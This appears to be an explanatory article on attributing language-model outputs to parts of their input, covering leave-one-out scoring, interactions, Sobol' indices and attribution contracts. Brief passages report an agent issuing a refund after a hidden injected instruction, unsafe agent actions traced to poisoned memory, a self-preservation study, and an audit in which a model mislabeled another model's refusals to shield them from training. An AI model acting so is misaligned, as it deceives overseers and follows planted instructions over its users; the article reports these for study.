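# When a language model's behavior can be attributed to a small part of its input

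## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to part of its input?

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output by pointing to parts of its input. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text or a label. An attribution usually assigns an importance score to each of some words, sentences or documents in the prompt. Developers use attributions to track down errors, and auditors use them to find out why a model misbehaved.

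Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as negative. Which word is responsible? "Fails" is the obvious candidate, but a reader understands the sentence correctly by combining it with "never". The model may have just counted two negative words. In that case, the error comes from both words and from the model's failure to combine them, which is not a word in the input.

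To make the question testable, an investigator chooses the input parts and the output score. The input parts are the units that the explanation may name, here the six words. The output score is the single number to explain, here the model's score for "positive". Masking means removing or replacing parts and running the model again. An attribution is the number given to each part for its share of the output score. Several parts have an interaction when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

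The misreading is invented, but the sentence comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on a model that reads it correctly. Masking "never" turned the score from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately credited both "never" and "fails" with the positive result, even though "fails" is usually a negative word. A poster by Kang and colleagues gives a simplified formula for the model's behavior on this sentence, with these terms: −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", −0.01 for "to", +0.37 for "impress", +0.70 for "never" with "fails", −0.53 for "never" with "impress", and +0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If each term counts only when all its words are present, the full sentence scores +0.44. Masking "never" lowers the score to −0.25 and masking "fails" lowers it to −0.62, but masking both leaves it at +0.36. The two separate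 drops add up to 1.75, while the joint drop is 0.08, and this gap is the interaction between the two words. In a worked example for the group's software, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer*, the pair "never" and "fails" has the largest term.

### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest attribution method deletes one part, leaves everything else alone and records how far the output score moves. Researchers call it leave-one-out. When the model writes text instead of choosing a label, the usual output score is the log-probability of the answer it originally gave. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula for part *i* as

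s_i = log p(Y | whole context) − log p(Y | context without part i),

where Y is the original answer and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. If deleting a sentence takes that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the sentence scores log 4, or about 1.39. A negative score means that the answer became likelier without the sentence.

The idea is about as old as current neural language processing. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) scored single words in film reviews by erasing them, and "foul" came out strongly negative in the otherwise favorable "a whole lot foul, freaky and funny". Inputs have since become longer. Scoring a prompt with *n* parts this way takes *n* extra runs of the model, which is a lot of computation when *n* is in the thousands. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that a much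 smaller number of runs, which does not grow with the length of the prompt, can estimate all the leave-one-out values to a chosen accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts fade out. They also warn that existing shortcuts can fail when parts of the context interact.

Speed and accuracy do not widen the question, however. Even perfect leave-one-out values describe only those prompts that lack exactly one part.

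### Necessity, sufficiency and share

Someone who says "this sentence caused the output" may mean that the sentence was necessary, so removing it would change the output. They may mean that it was sufficient, so keeping it and removing everything else would preserve the output. Or they may mean that it had most of the influence on the output. People switch between these meanings without noticing, partly because "caused" covers all of them.

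Each claim requires a different procedure. Leave-one-out tests necessity, and masking everything except the part in question tests sufficiency. No single experiment can measure a part's share, because the investigator must first choose a rule for dividing the output score among the parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys many such rules and describes attribution in this sense, as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among its inputs. The rules often give different results for the same prediction, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that none is free of assumptions.

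In real models, necessity and sufficiency can rank the parts of an input differently. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both on eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, counting one GPT model at four levels of reasoning effort as four. In one task, the model read a synthetic client profile with 18 fields, picked one of 13 financial advisors and named three fields as the most influential in its choice. To score a field's necessity, the team swapped its value for a contrasting one and counted how often the recommendation changed. To score its sufficiency, they kept the field, blanked out the other 17 and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. They ranked the three named fields by each score, and the two rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. In a second task, rating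 how risky a prompt was, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since each score is based on three trials and each ranking on three fields, but probably not all of it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), which studied machine-learning models more generally, found that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify either necessary or sufficient features.

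### Four small functions

Four functions of two inputs show how the claims differ. Let A and B each equal 1 when its part of the prompt is present and 0 when it is missing. The table starts from a prompt that contains both parts.

| Function | Both present | A deleted | B deleted | Both deleted | A necessary? | A sufficient? | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | half of 2 |
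| AND: 1 if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | half of 1 |
| OR: 1 if at least one is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | half of 1 |
| Exclusive-or: 1 if exactly one is present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | nothing to divide |

In the sum, each input adds its own amount regardless of the other, like two separate compliments in a review. Deleting either A or B alone lowers the output by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 2. The sum is the only one of the four functions that single deletions fully account for.

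AND describes a question that needs two documents. Kang and colleagues use the example "What is the weather like during Rio Carnival?", where one document places the carnival in summer and another describes summer in Brazil. The model can't answer if either document is missing. Leave-one-out therefore gives each document a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the whole output is worth only 1.

With OR, the error is in the opposite direction. For example, when two documents contain the same fact, the model can still answer if either one is removed. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore zero, which suggests that neither document mattered, but the model can't answer when both are deleted.

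The film review follows the same exclusive-or pattern, if 1 stands for a negative verdict. The sentence sounds like a complaint when it contains only one of the words "never" and "fails", but it is praise when it contains both or neither. Deleting either word therefore flips the verdict, and deleting both restores it.

A and B are interchangeable in all four functions, so a rule that treats like inputs alike must give them equal shares of the difference between "both present" and "both deleted". The share column therefore gives A one half under both AND and OR, even though A is necessary but not sufficient under AND, and sufficient but not necessary under OR. An investigator cannot tell from the share alone which of these cases holds, and so cannot predict what will happen if they delete A. Under exclusive-or the difference is zero, so both shares are zero, even though each input can reverse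 the result.

Necessity, sufficiency and share agree when the output depends on only one input, as in a function that equals A. Most people presumably have this case in mind when they say that a sentence caused an output.

### One output or many

All of this concerns one output for one prompt, which researchers call a local explanation. A global explanation covers a model's behavior over many prompts. The same part of the input can appear to matter in one kind of explanation and not in the other. Under exclusive-or, deleting A raises the output when B is present and lowers it when B is absent. If B is present in half of a set of prompts, the average effect of deleting A is zero, even though the deletion changes the output on every prompt. In an essay on attribution, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a function that multiplies *x* by *y*. When *y* is zero, *x* makes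 no difference to the output, though it may matter a great deal on typical inputs.

The advisor experiment shows this with real models. Globally, how often the models named each of the 18 client fields correlated closely with the field's average necessity (0.903). But Pawar and colleagues found that in 57.6% of individual recommendations, the model left out a field that scored higher on necessity than the weakest field it named. So the models' explanations were a good guide to which fields matter in general, but they often missed at least one of the three that mattered most for a given client.

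Masking many combinations of parts in a single prompt still gives a local explanation, because every variant comes from that one prompt. Researchers can use these experiments to measure how much of the variation in the output score comes from parts acting alone and how much comes from interactions between them.

### Why debuggers and auditors care

A developer who attributes a failure to the wrong part of the input will fix the wrong thing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent, a language model that can take actions through software tools, which receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the money and writes a polite confirmation. A developer who blames the step that issued the money has found only the result of an earlier decision. Other failures have no single cause. *Long-Horizon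 Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) traces one unsafe action mainly to an instruction stored in the agent's memory, but another to several exchanges that built a pretext, followed by a user's request.

Attribution can affect what kind of problem auditors think they have. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, changing the instructions let researchers choose between an alarming explanation of a model's behavior (a drive to survive) and a mundane one (unclear wording).

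An audit in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the exact attribution claim matters. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, read transcripts in which another model refused an instruction, and labeled whether that model had complied. One sentence in the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant", the correct label, to discourage similar behavior in future models. Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls with that sentence and 27.8% without it.

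So the sentence was necessary for much of the mislabeling, but not sufficient. When the team kept it and tightened the definition of compliance, wrong labels fell to 6.7%, largely because the model declined to give a label at all. Deleting the sentence removed 57.8 percentage points of mislabeling and tightening the definition removed 78.9, which add up to more than the original 85.6. Neither figure can be read as a share of the total, because the two effects overlap, much as they do under AND.

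MacLeod and colleagues write, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" They reason that any function of several inputs splits into an average value, a contribution from each input alone, a further term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the inputs at once. Explaining an output with a list of single contributions drops every other term. This is a good approximation when the dropped terms are small, but the list can't show whether they are. They give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English one doesn't change the classifier's output, so no single word appears to matter.

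The argument is strongest against claims about what share of an output a part of the input accounts for, and against using single scores to predict the effect of a larger edit. It doesn't affect the claim that a sentence was necessary, because if deleting the sentence changed the output, it did so whether or not the sentence interacts with anything. However, fixing a model's error often involves larger edits. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a reasoning error that barely changed when they replaced the word with the highest single scores, but nearly disappeared when they replaced four words together.

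MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes little computation: remove a set of parts together and compare the change with the sum of the changes from removing them one by one. The two match for the sum function but differ for AND (a joint change of 1 against a sum of 2), OR (1 against 0) and exclusive-or (0 against 2). A mismatch proves that some parts in the set interact, but not which ones. A match is weaker evidence that none do, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Nobody can run the check on every set, since even a prompt of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

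## How is variation in the output divided among inputs and their interactions?

Suppose an investigator runs a model thousands of times, each time masking a random selection of the prompt's parts and recording the output score. The variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the mean) measures how much they differ from run to run. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides this variance among the inputs and their interactions. Statisticians and engineers developed the method for computer simulations. An investigator can use it on any model they can run, without understanding the model's inner workings.

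The standard method assumes that the inputs vary independently. They often don't in ordinary data, but an investigator can make them independent by flipping a separate coin for each part of the prompt, keeping the part on heads and masking it on tails. With fair coins, each part is present in about half of the runs. Other masking rules can give different results for the same model.

### Building the terms

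Write f for the output score as a function of the inputs, and f₀ for its mean over all runs. The main effect of an input A is the average output score among runs where A has a given value, minus the mean:

f_A(a) = E[f | A = a] − f₀.

Here E[f | A = a] is a conditional expectation, the average of f over the runs that meet the condition after the bar. The pair term for A and B starts from the average over runs where both inputs have given values. It then subtracts what the mean and the two main effects already account for:

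f_AB(a, b) = E[f | A = a, B = b] − f_A(a) − f_B(b) − f₀.

The terms for larger sets are defined the same way. For any set S of inputs, f_S is the average output score given the values of the inputs in S, minus the mean and the terms of all smaller sets inside S. When S contains all the inputs, there is nothing left to average over, so the terms add up to f exactly. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) gives this recursive definition. The result is called the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition, or functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance").

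With fair coins, the AND function equals 1 in a quarter of the runs, when A and B are both present, so its mean is 1/4. When A is present, the output is 1 half of the time, so A's main effect is 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4. When A is missing, the output is always 0, so A's main effect is −1/4. B has the same main effects. If both are present, the mean and main effects add up to 3/4, but the output is 1, so the pair term is +1/4. If only A is present, the mean and main effects add up to 1/4, but the output is 0, so the pair term is −1/4.

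### Why the variances add up

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs when the others stay fixed. A main effect does so because its definition subtracts the mean. For the pair term, averaging over A with B fixed at b turns the conditional expectation into E[f | B = b], which equals f₀ + f_B(b) by the definition of B's main effect. The main effect of A averages to zero, so subtracting f₀ and f_B(b) leaves zero. This step requires A and B to be independent, because otherwise the runs with B = b would contain a different mix of values of A than the runs as a whole. Owen notes that a proof by induction covers sets of every size.

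It follows that any two different terms f_S and f_T are uncorrelated. Since the sets differ, some input belongs to one of them and not to the other. Say it belongs to S. Hold all the other inputs fixed and average the product f_S × f_T over this one. The value of f_T doesn't change and f_S averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. When an investigator squares f − f₀ and takes the average, all the products of different terms therefore vanish, leaving

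Var(f) = the sum of Var(f_S) over all non-empty sets S.

In the AND example, the two main effects and the pair term are each either +1/4 or −1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16. The variances add up to 3/16, which is the variance of the output, since it equals 1 a quarter of the time.

Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, mention entropy as another measure of spread but recommend variance wherever the application allows it. In support of variance, Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, cite a theorem that it is, up to a constant factor, the only continuous and non-negative measure that adds up when independent quantities are summed. Variance can still be the wrong choice for an auditor concerned with a rare, harmful output, since the inputs that drive most of the variance may not be the ones that produce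 the rare cases.

### First-order, closed and total indices

Dividing the variance of each term by Var(f) turns it into a share, and all the shares add up to 1. Three indices combine these shares in different ways:

- The first-order index of an input is the share of its main effect alone.
- The closed index of a set of inputs is the combined share of all terms whose inputs all lie inside the set. It equals the share of variance that someone could predict from knowing the values of those inputs.
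- The total index of an input or a set is the combined share of every term that contains at least one of its members, including interactions with inputs outside the set.

Owen calls the closed and total indices the lower and upper Sobol' indices. For a single input, the closed index equals the first-order index. Every term either contains only inputs from a given set or contains at least one input from outside it, so the closed index of the set and the total index of all the remaining inputs add up to 1.

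The first-order indices of all the inputs add up to at most 1, because all the shares, including those of interactions, are non-negative and add up to 1. The first-order indices add up to exactly 1 only if there are no interactions. The total indices add up to at least 1, because the share of a main effect counts toward one input's total index, that of a pair interaction toward two, and that of a triple interaction toward three.

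The sum of the single-input total indices is the mean dimension. Because each term counts once for every input in it, the mean dimension is the average number of inputs per term, weighted by variance. It equals 1 when the inputs act separately and rises as larger interactions account for more of the variance. Owen compares it with an older measure, effective dimension, which is the smallest *s* such that terms with at most *s* inputs account for nearly all (typically 99%) of the variance. The mean dimension is much easier to estimate. It is also a finer measure, since two functions that both have an effective dimension of 2 may have mean dimensions of 1.03 and 1.05.

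With fair coins, the four functions of two inputs come out as follows:

| Function | Variance | First-order index of A | First-order index of B | Share of the interaction | Total index of A | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AND | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| OR | 3/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Exclusive-or | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

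Main effects make up two-thirds of the variance of AND, even though it gives no output unless both inputs are present, because knowing only that A is present already raises the expected output. The same fraction appears in genetics. Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, considers a trait that increases only when a person has two gene variants together. If each variant is present with probability one half, adding up the separate gene effects captures two-thirds of the genetic variance.

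For exclusive-or, main effects account for none of the variation in the output. Gao and Zhao use an equivalent example, in which the output is the product of two inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. An observer who records only one input and the output will find no statistical relationship between them and will probably conclude, wrongly, that the input has no effect.

### Which input to fix first, and which to ignore

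Saltelli and colleagues warn that each measure of importance produces its own ranking, so an analyst should decide what "important" means before choosing a measure. They call this decision a "setting" and pair the first-order index with one setting and the total index with another.

The setting for the first-order index is factor prioritization. In the words of an earlier book, Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice*, ask which input's uncertainty an analyst should eliminate to reduce the output's variance the most. The variance of f always splits into two pieces:

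Var(f) = Var(E[f | A]) + E[Var(f | A)].

The second piece is the average variance that remains after the analyst learns A's value. The first piece is therefore the expected reduction in variance, and dividing it by Var(f) gives A's first-order index. The 2008 book calls choosing an input by its expected reduction a gamble, because the actual reduction depends on the value the analyst finds. Under AND, learning that B is missing removes all the variance, but learning that B is present raises it from 3/16 to 1/4, because the output then depends entirely on A. The average remaining variance is 1/8, which is one-third less than 3/16, matching B's first-order index.

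The contents of a prompt are already known, so the setting needs a small change for prompts. Suppose someone must guess the output score of a randomly masked prompt and can first check whether one part of their choice is present. Checking the part with the highest first-order index reduces the expected squared error of the guess the most.

The total index belongs to the setting of factor fixing, where the analyst wants to know which inputs they can hold at any value without affecting the output. The total index of A equals

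E[Var(f | all inputs except A)] / Var(f),

the average variance that A still causes once everything else is known. If A has no influence, this is zero. Conversely, if the average is zero, the variance must be zero for every combination of the other inputs that can occur, since variances are never negative. So an analyst can safely ignore an input exactly when its total index is zero. A first-order index of zero isn't enough, as exclusive-or shows.

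Saltelli and colleagues give a more realistic example, an index that is a weighted sum of four measurements. Statistical offices might supply the measurements and experts the weights, and both are uncertain. Each measurement is zero on average, so raising its weight is as likely to lower the sum as to raise it, and all four weights have first-order indices of zero. However, the largest total index among the weights is 0.578, and interactions between measurements and weights account for about 80% of the variance. An analyst who dropped the weights because their first-order indices are zero would badly misjudge the model.

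A part with a small but nonzero total index can still have a large effect on the output for the original prompt. Suppose that part Z adds 1 to the output score whenever it is present, while part X adds 1 only if ten other parts are also present. If a fair coin decides whether each part is kept, those ten are all present in only one run out of 1,024 on average, so X has a total index of about 0.001. But deleting X from the complete prompt lowers the score by 1, as much as deleting Z does.

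### Where the indices came from

Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who divided the variance in experiments that combine a limited number of values for each factor. Wassily Hoeffding generalized the decomposition to functions of continuous inputs in 1948. In 1969 Ilya Sobol' derived it differently, building the terms up from simple functions instead of breaking f down.

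According to Saltelli and colleagues, chemists were the first to use variance-based sensitivity analysis, in the early 1970s, but their method was hard to program and few others adopted it. Sobol' published indices for arbitrary sets of inputs in 1990, and an English translation followed in 1993. Sources differ on who introduced the total index. Owen attributes the general version for sets of inputs to Sobol'. Saltelli and colleagues write that it follows directly from Sobol's approach, but that Homma and Saltelli introduced it explicitly in 1996 and made it practical to compute. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) also credits Homma and Saltelli.

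A function of *n* inputs has 2ⁿ − 1 terms besides the mean. With 10 inputs there are 1,023, which Saltelli and colleagues consider too many to look at in practice. They recommend reporting a first-order and a total index for each input, which makes 20 numbers. Analysts can estimate these from runs that share some of their input values, without working out the individual terms.

### On/off masks and the Fourier transform

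When each input is either present or masked, the decomposition takes a simpler form. For each part *i*, let s_i be +1 if the part is present and −1 if it is masked. Any function of on/off parts is a sum of products of these signs, each multiplied by a constant:

f = the sum over all sets S of c_S × (the product of s_i for all *i* in S).

This is the Boolean Fourier transform of f, and the constants c_S are its coefficients. For example, AND equals 1/4 + s_A/4 + s_B/4 + s_A s_B/4, OR equals 3/4 + s_A/4 + s_B/4 − s_A s_B/4, and exclusive-or equals 1/2 − s_A s_B/2.

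With fair coins, each of these products is one of the terms of the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. To see why, fix the parts in a set S and average over all the others. Any product that includes a part from outside S averages to zero, because that part's sign is +1 and −1 equally often. Only the products for S and for the smaller sets inside it remain. Subtracting the terms of the smaller sets leaves f_S = c_S × (the product of the signs in S). That product is always +1 or −1, with a mean of zero, so

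Var(f_S) = c_S².

The variance of each term is thus the square of one Fourier coefficient. This is close to Sobol's construction, which Owen describes as expanding f in uncorrelated basis functions and grouping those that involve the same inputs. For on/off inputs, each group contains a single product.

The share of the variance due to interactions grows quickly as a condition gets longer. If the output is 1 only when ten parts are all present, all 1,023 coefficients other than the mean equal 1/1,024, so every set of parts has the same share of the variance. The ten main effects together then account for less than 1% of the variance, compared with two-thirds when the condition has two parts. Each of the ten parts has a total index of about 0.5, and the mean dimension is about 5.

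Kang and colleagues' simplified formula for "Her acting never fails to impress" mixes main effects and interactions. Keeping or masking each word with a fair coin gives these values:

| Words | Fourier coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| never | −0.061 | 2.5% |
| fails | −0.009 | 0.1% |
| to | −0.005 | less than 0.1% |
| impress | +0.174 | 19.9% |
| never, fails | +0.296 | 58.0% |
| never, impress | −0.011 | 0.1% |
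| fails, impress | +0.121 | 9.7% |
| never, fails, impress | +0.121 | 9.7% |

The word "fails" has almost no effect on the score on average, because it lowers the score in some masked versions and raises it in others, depending mainly on whether "never" is present. Its first-order index is about 0.0005, but its total index is 0.77, the highest of any word. "Never" has a total index of 0.70 and "impress" 0.39, and the mean dimension is 1.87. All the words' main effects together account for 22% of the variance.

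In the original formula, the largest number was the +0.97 for all three words together, but here that triple accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The results differ because the formula measures effects from a sentence in which every word is missing, whereas the Hoeffding–Sobol terms measure them from the average over all masked versions. Gao and Zhao call a decomposition that starts from one fixed input an anchored decomposition. The +0.97 applies only in the one masked version out of eight that has all three words, and part of it is included in the averages for smaller sets.

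### The value of a term at one input

A variance describes a term over many runs, but someone explaining a single output may want to know what the term contributes to that output. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define an interaction for one fixed input. They start from the Wick product, an existing tool for splitting up products of variables, and extend it to arbitrary functions. For a function of two inputs whose actual values are x₀ and y₀, their interaction is

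ω(x₀, y₀) = f(x₀, y₀) − E[f(x₀, Y)] − E[f(X, y₀)] + 2E_sep[f] − E_joint[f].

E_sep is the average of f when X and Y come from separate random draws. E_joint is the average when both come from the same example, which preserves any relationship between them. If X and Y are independent, the two averages are equal and the last two terms reduce to +E[f]. The formula then gives the pair term f_XY at (x₀, y₀).

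In their worked example, f multiplies x by y. If μ_X and μ_Y are the means of X and Y, the interaction simplifies to

ω(x₀, y₀) = (x₀ − μ_X)(y₀ − μ_Y) − Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of the product (X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y). The interaction therefore measures how far x₀ and y₀ depart from their means together, relative to the average for X and Y. The covariance is zero when the inputs are independent.

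Suppose X and Y are independent, each with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The output then has a variance of 9, and the interaction contributes 1 of this. At x₀ = 5 and y₀ = 4, the output is 20. The mean accounts for 4 of this, the main effect of X for 6, the main effect of Y for 4 and the interaction for 6. So the interaction makes up one-ninth of the variance but 6 of the 16 points by which this output exceeds the mean. At x₀ = 2, the interaction contributes nothing, whatever the value of y₀.

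The difference is smaller with fair-coin masks. Each term equals either its Fourier coefficient c_S or −c_S in every masked version, and it equals c_S in the complete prompt because all the signs there are +1. The complete film review scores 0.63 more than the average masked version, and the pair "never" and "fails" contributes 0.30 of that.

Shares of variance don't show whether an interaction is positive or negative, because they are computed from squared effects. AND and OR have identical variances and indices, but in the complete prompt their interactions are +1/4 and −1/4. A positive interaction means that the two parts together raise the output by more than their main effects predict, as when answering a question requires both documents. A negative interaction means that they raise it by less, as when two documents repeat the same fact.

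MacLeod and colleagues propose using interactions at single inputs to watch for unfamiliar behavior. A developer would first measure these interactions on data that people have carefully supervised, then check whether the model shows new ones after deployment. They argue that a new interaction would differ in kind from a somewhat higher or lower score for an individual input.

### Who gets the credit for an interaction?

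The decomposition assigns each interaction to a set of inputs and does not divide it among them. Under AND, A's share of the variance is 1/3 if the interaction counts toward neither input (the first-order index), 2/3 if it counts fully toward both (the total index), and 1/2 if it is split equally (Shapley values). All three figures correctly describe the same function, so a claim that A "accounts for" some percentage of the variance is incomplete without the rule used to calculate it.

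Gao and Zhao prove that the total index is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of conditions, such as that the order in which the inputs are listed must not matter. The proof supports using the total index to measure how much a set of inputs matters as a whole, but the index doesn't divide the credit among the inputs in the set. Under AND, the total indices of A and B still add up to 4/3 rather than 1.

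Another approach is to report the overlap itself. The superset importance of a set is the combined variance of every term that contains the whole set, so for A and B it includes the pair term, every triple with both A and B in it, and so on. Owen credits the measure to Giles Hooker, who used it in 2004 to find out what would be lost by dropping all such interactions from a function. Liu and Owen published a formula for it in 2006. For a pair, holding all other inputs fixed within each comparison, superset importance equals

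Var( f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b) ) / 4,

where a and b are random starting values and a′ and b′ are fresh random replacements. The expression inside the parentheses is the joint change minus the two separate ones, as in MacLeod and colleagues' quick check for interactions. Superset importance averages its square over many random cases.

In the film review, the pair term for "never" and "fails" accounts for 58% of the variance. The pair's superset importance is 68% because it also includes the triple with "impress". If a pair's superset importance is zero, the analyst can rule out every larger interaction that contains the pair.

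Gao and Zhao draw total indices as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, with superset importance as the overlap. Zhao applies the idea to 1994 survey data on income, extending the indices to inputs that can affect one another. Among people over 60, sex accounted for 9.5% of the variation in the logarithm of income and education for 12.3%. Since 3.0% belonged to both, the two together accounted for 18.8%.

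All these shares also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Gao and Zhao give an example equivalent to this one. Let A and B be independent and randomly +1 or −1, let C be their product, and let the output equal B. If the analyst lists A and B as the inputs, A has a total index of 0. But the output also equals A × C, and A and C are independent too. If the analyst lists A and C, the function is an exclusive-or and A has a total index of 1, although the output in every run is the same as before. Gao and Zhao resolve this by treating the two formulas as different causal models, which predict different results when someone changes A. With a language model, an investigator can change the prompt and see which prediction is right, but must first decide what the parts are and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

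## What must be specified before an attribution has a definite answer?

A classifier produces one output for each input, so it is usually clear what an attribution should explain. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and takes each new token as input for the next. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

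p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Each token of the answer except the last is first an output of the model and then an input to the prediction of every later token. The investigator therefore has to choose whether the model's own words count as "input".

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". Which words explain "noir"? After "Le chien est", French grammar makes an adjective likely, so the words the model has just written are a large part of the answer. But someone who wants to know where the color came from expects the answer "black". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses this example to argue that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the investigator has made five choices, which Nguyen calls an attribution contract:

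| Choice | One setting for the translation | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of the target | probability of the target |
| What stays fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" |
| Target output | "noir" | the whole French sentence |
| Generation process | one token after another | repeated refinement of a full draft |
| Parts eligible for a score | the prompt and "Le chien est" | the prompt only |

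When "Le chien est" is held fixed, the model still receives those words, but the investigator never varies them and gives them no score. In Nguyen's illustration, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" when those words can be scored, and to "black" when they are fixed.

The generation process matters because not all language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a blank or scrambled draft and fills it in over many steps. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an investigator can ask which step determined that the answer would be Paris instead of another capital. The eligible parts are then steps, so masking words can't answer the question.

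Nguyen describes a mistake that follows from leaving these choices unstated. A developer finds an invented fact in a model's summary and scores all the text before it. Most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source document, so the developer concludes that the document played no part in the error. But the scores only show what helped to predict the next token. To find out which passage of the document led to the invented fact, the developer has to hold the preceding words of the summary fixed and score only the document.

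Nguyen measured how large the difference can be in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and the scores came from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, measured by absolute value, the question received 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) received 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to an opening marker with no content.

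When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the order of the prompt tokens also changed. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, and the two top-five lists shared slightly more than half of their tokens. So removing the generated tokens from the first explanation doesn't produce the second, because the prompt tokens would stay in the same order. The 29% figure comes from one model, one method and short answers, and would probably be different for a long summary.

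Existing tools can also be classified by these five choices. According to Nguyen, ContextCite scores the sources in a prompt for their effect on the whole answer, while Inseq and Captum usually score all the preceding tokens for their effect on a single next token. Their results for the same answer can therefore differ without any of them being wrong.

### Turning an answer into a number

Even for the same target token, the attribution can depend on which score is used. Nguyen compared the token's probability, its log-probability and its logit (the raw number from which the model computes the probability). The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. How much the rankings differ depends on the attribution method. With leave-one-out, probability and log-probability always rank the parts the same way, because a part whose removal lowers the probability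 more also lowers the log-probability more.

Whether two parts of a prompt interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in probabilities or log-probabilities. Suppose that an answer has a probability of 0.8 with the full prompt, 0.4 without part A, 0.4 without part B and 0.2 without both. The separate drops in probability add up to 0.8, but the joint drop is 0.6, so A and B interact. In log-probabilities, each separate deletion lowers the value by log 2 and the joint deletion lowers it by log 4, which is exactly the sum, so A and B work independently on that scale.

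Many commercial models return only text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, handle this case with scalarizers, functions that turn an output text into a number. Most of their scalarizers measure how similar the model's answer to an altered input is to its original answer. In their example, a model reads a short biography and answers "Where was Beyoncé born?" with "She was born and raised in Houston". After they remove "and raised" from the biography, the model answers "She was born in Houston", and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The new answer is just as correct, but the score measures closeness to the original wording. The attribution therefore explains why the model used that wording, not why it named the right city.

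Answers can also differ by chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" rather than "no" 60% of the time with the full prompt and 50% of the time with one sentence removed. Two answers to the full prompt will differ 48% of the time, and an answer to the full prompt will differ from an answer to the shortened one 50% of the time. Comparing a single answer to each prompt therefore gives almost no evidence about the sentence's effect.

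Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare whole distributions of answers instead. They replace a token with one of its nearest neighbors in meaning and sample many answers to both prompts. Then they measure how similar the original answers are to each other and to the new answers. If the token has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They measure similarity of meaning, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same answer. They note that the distance between the distributions is a design choice and users can substitute another.

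A usable output score is thus always a property of the distribution of answers. It may be an average similarity, how often the model says "yes", or the probability of one particular answer. If the model reports probabilities, the investigator can measure the last of these without sampling, by appending the original answer to each masked prompt and reading off its probability. Nguyen points out that letting the model write a new answer each time addresses a different question.

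Ignoring the randomness would make a variance decomposition overstate interactions. If the investigator draws one random answer for each masked prompt and treats its score as exact, the noise spreads evenly over all the Fourier terms. With ten parts, 1,013 of the 1,023 terms other than the mean are interactions, so nearly all of the noise would be counted as interaction.

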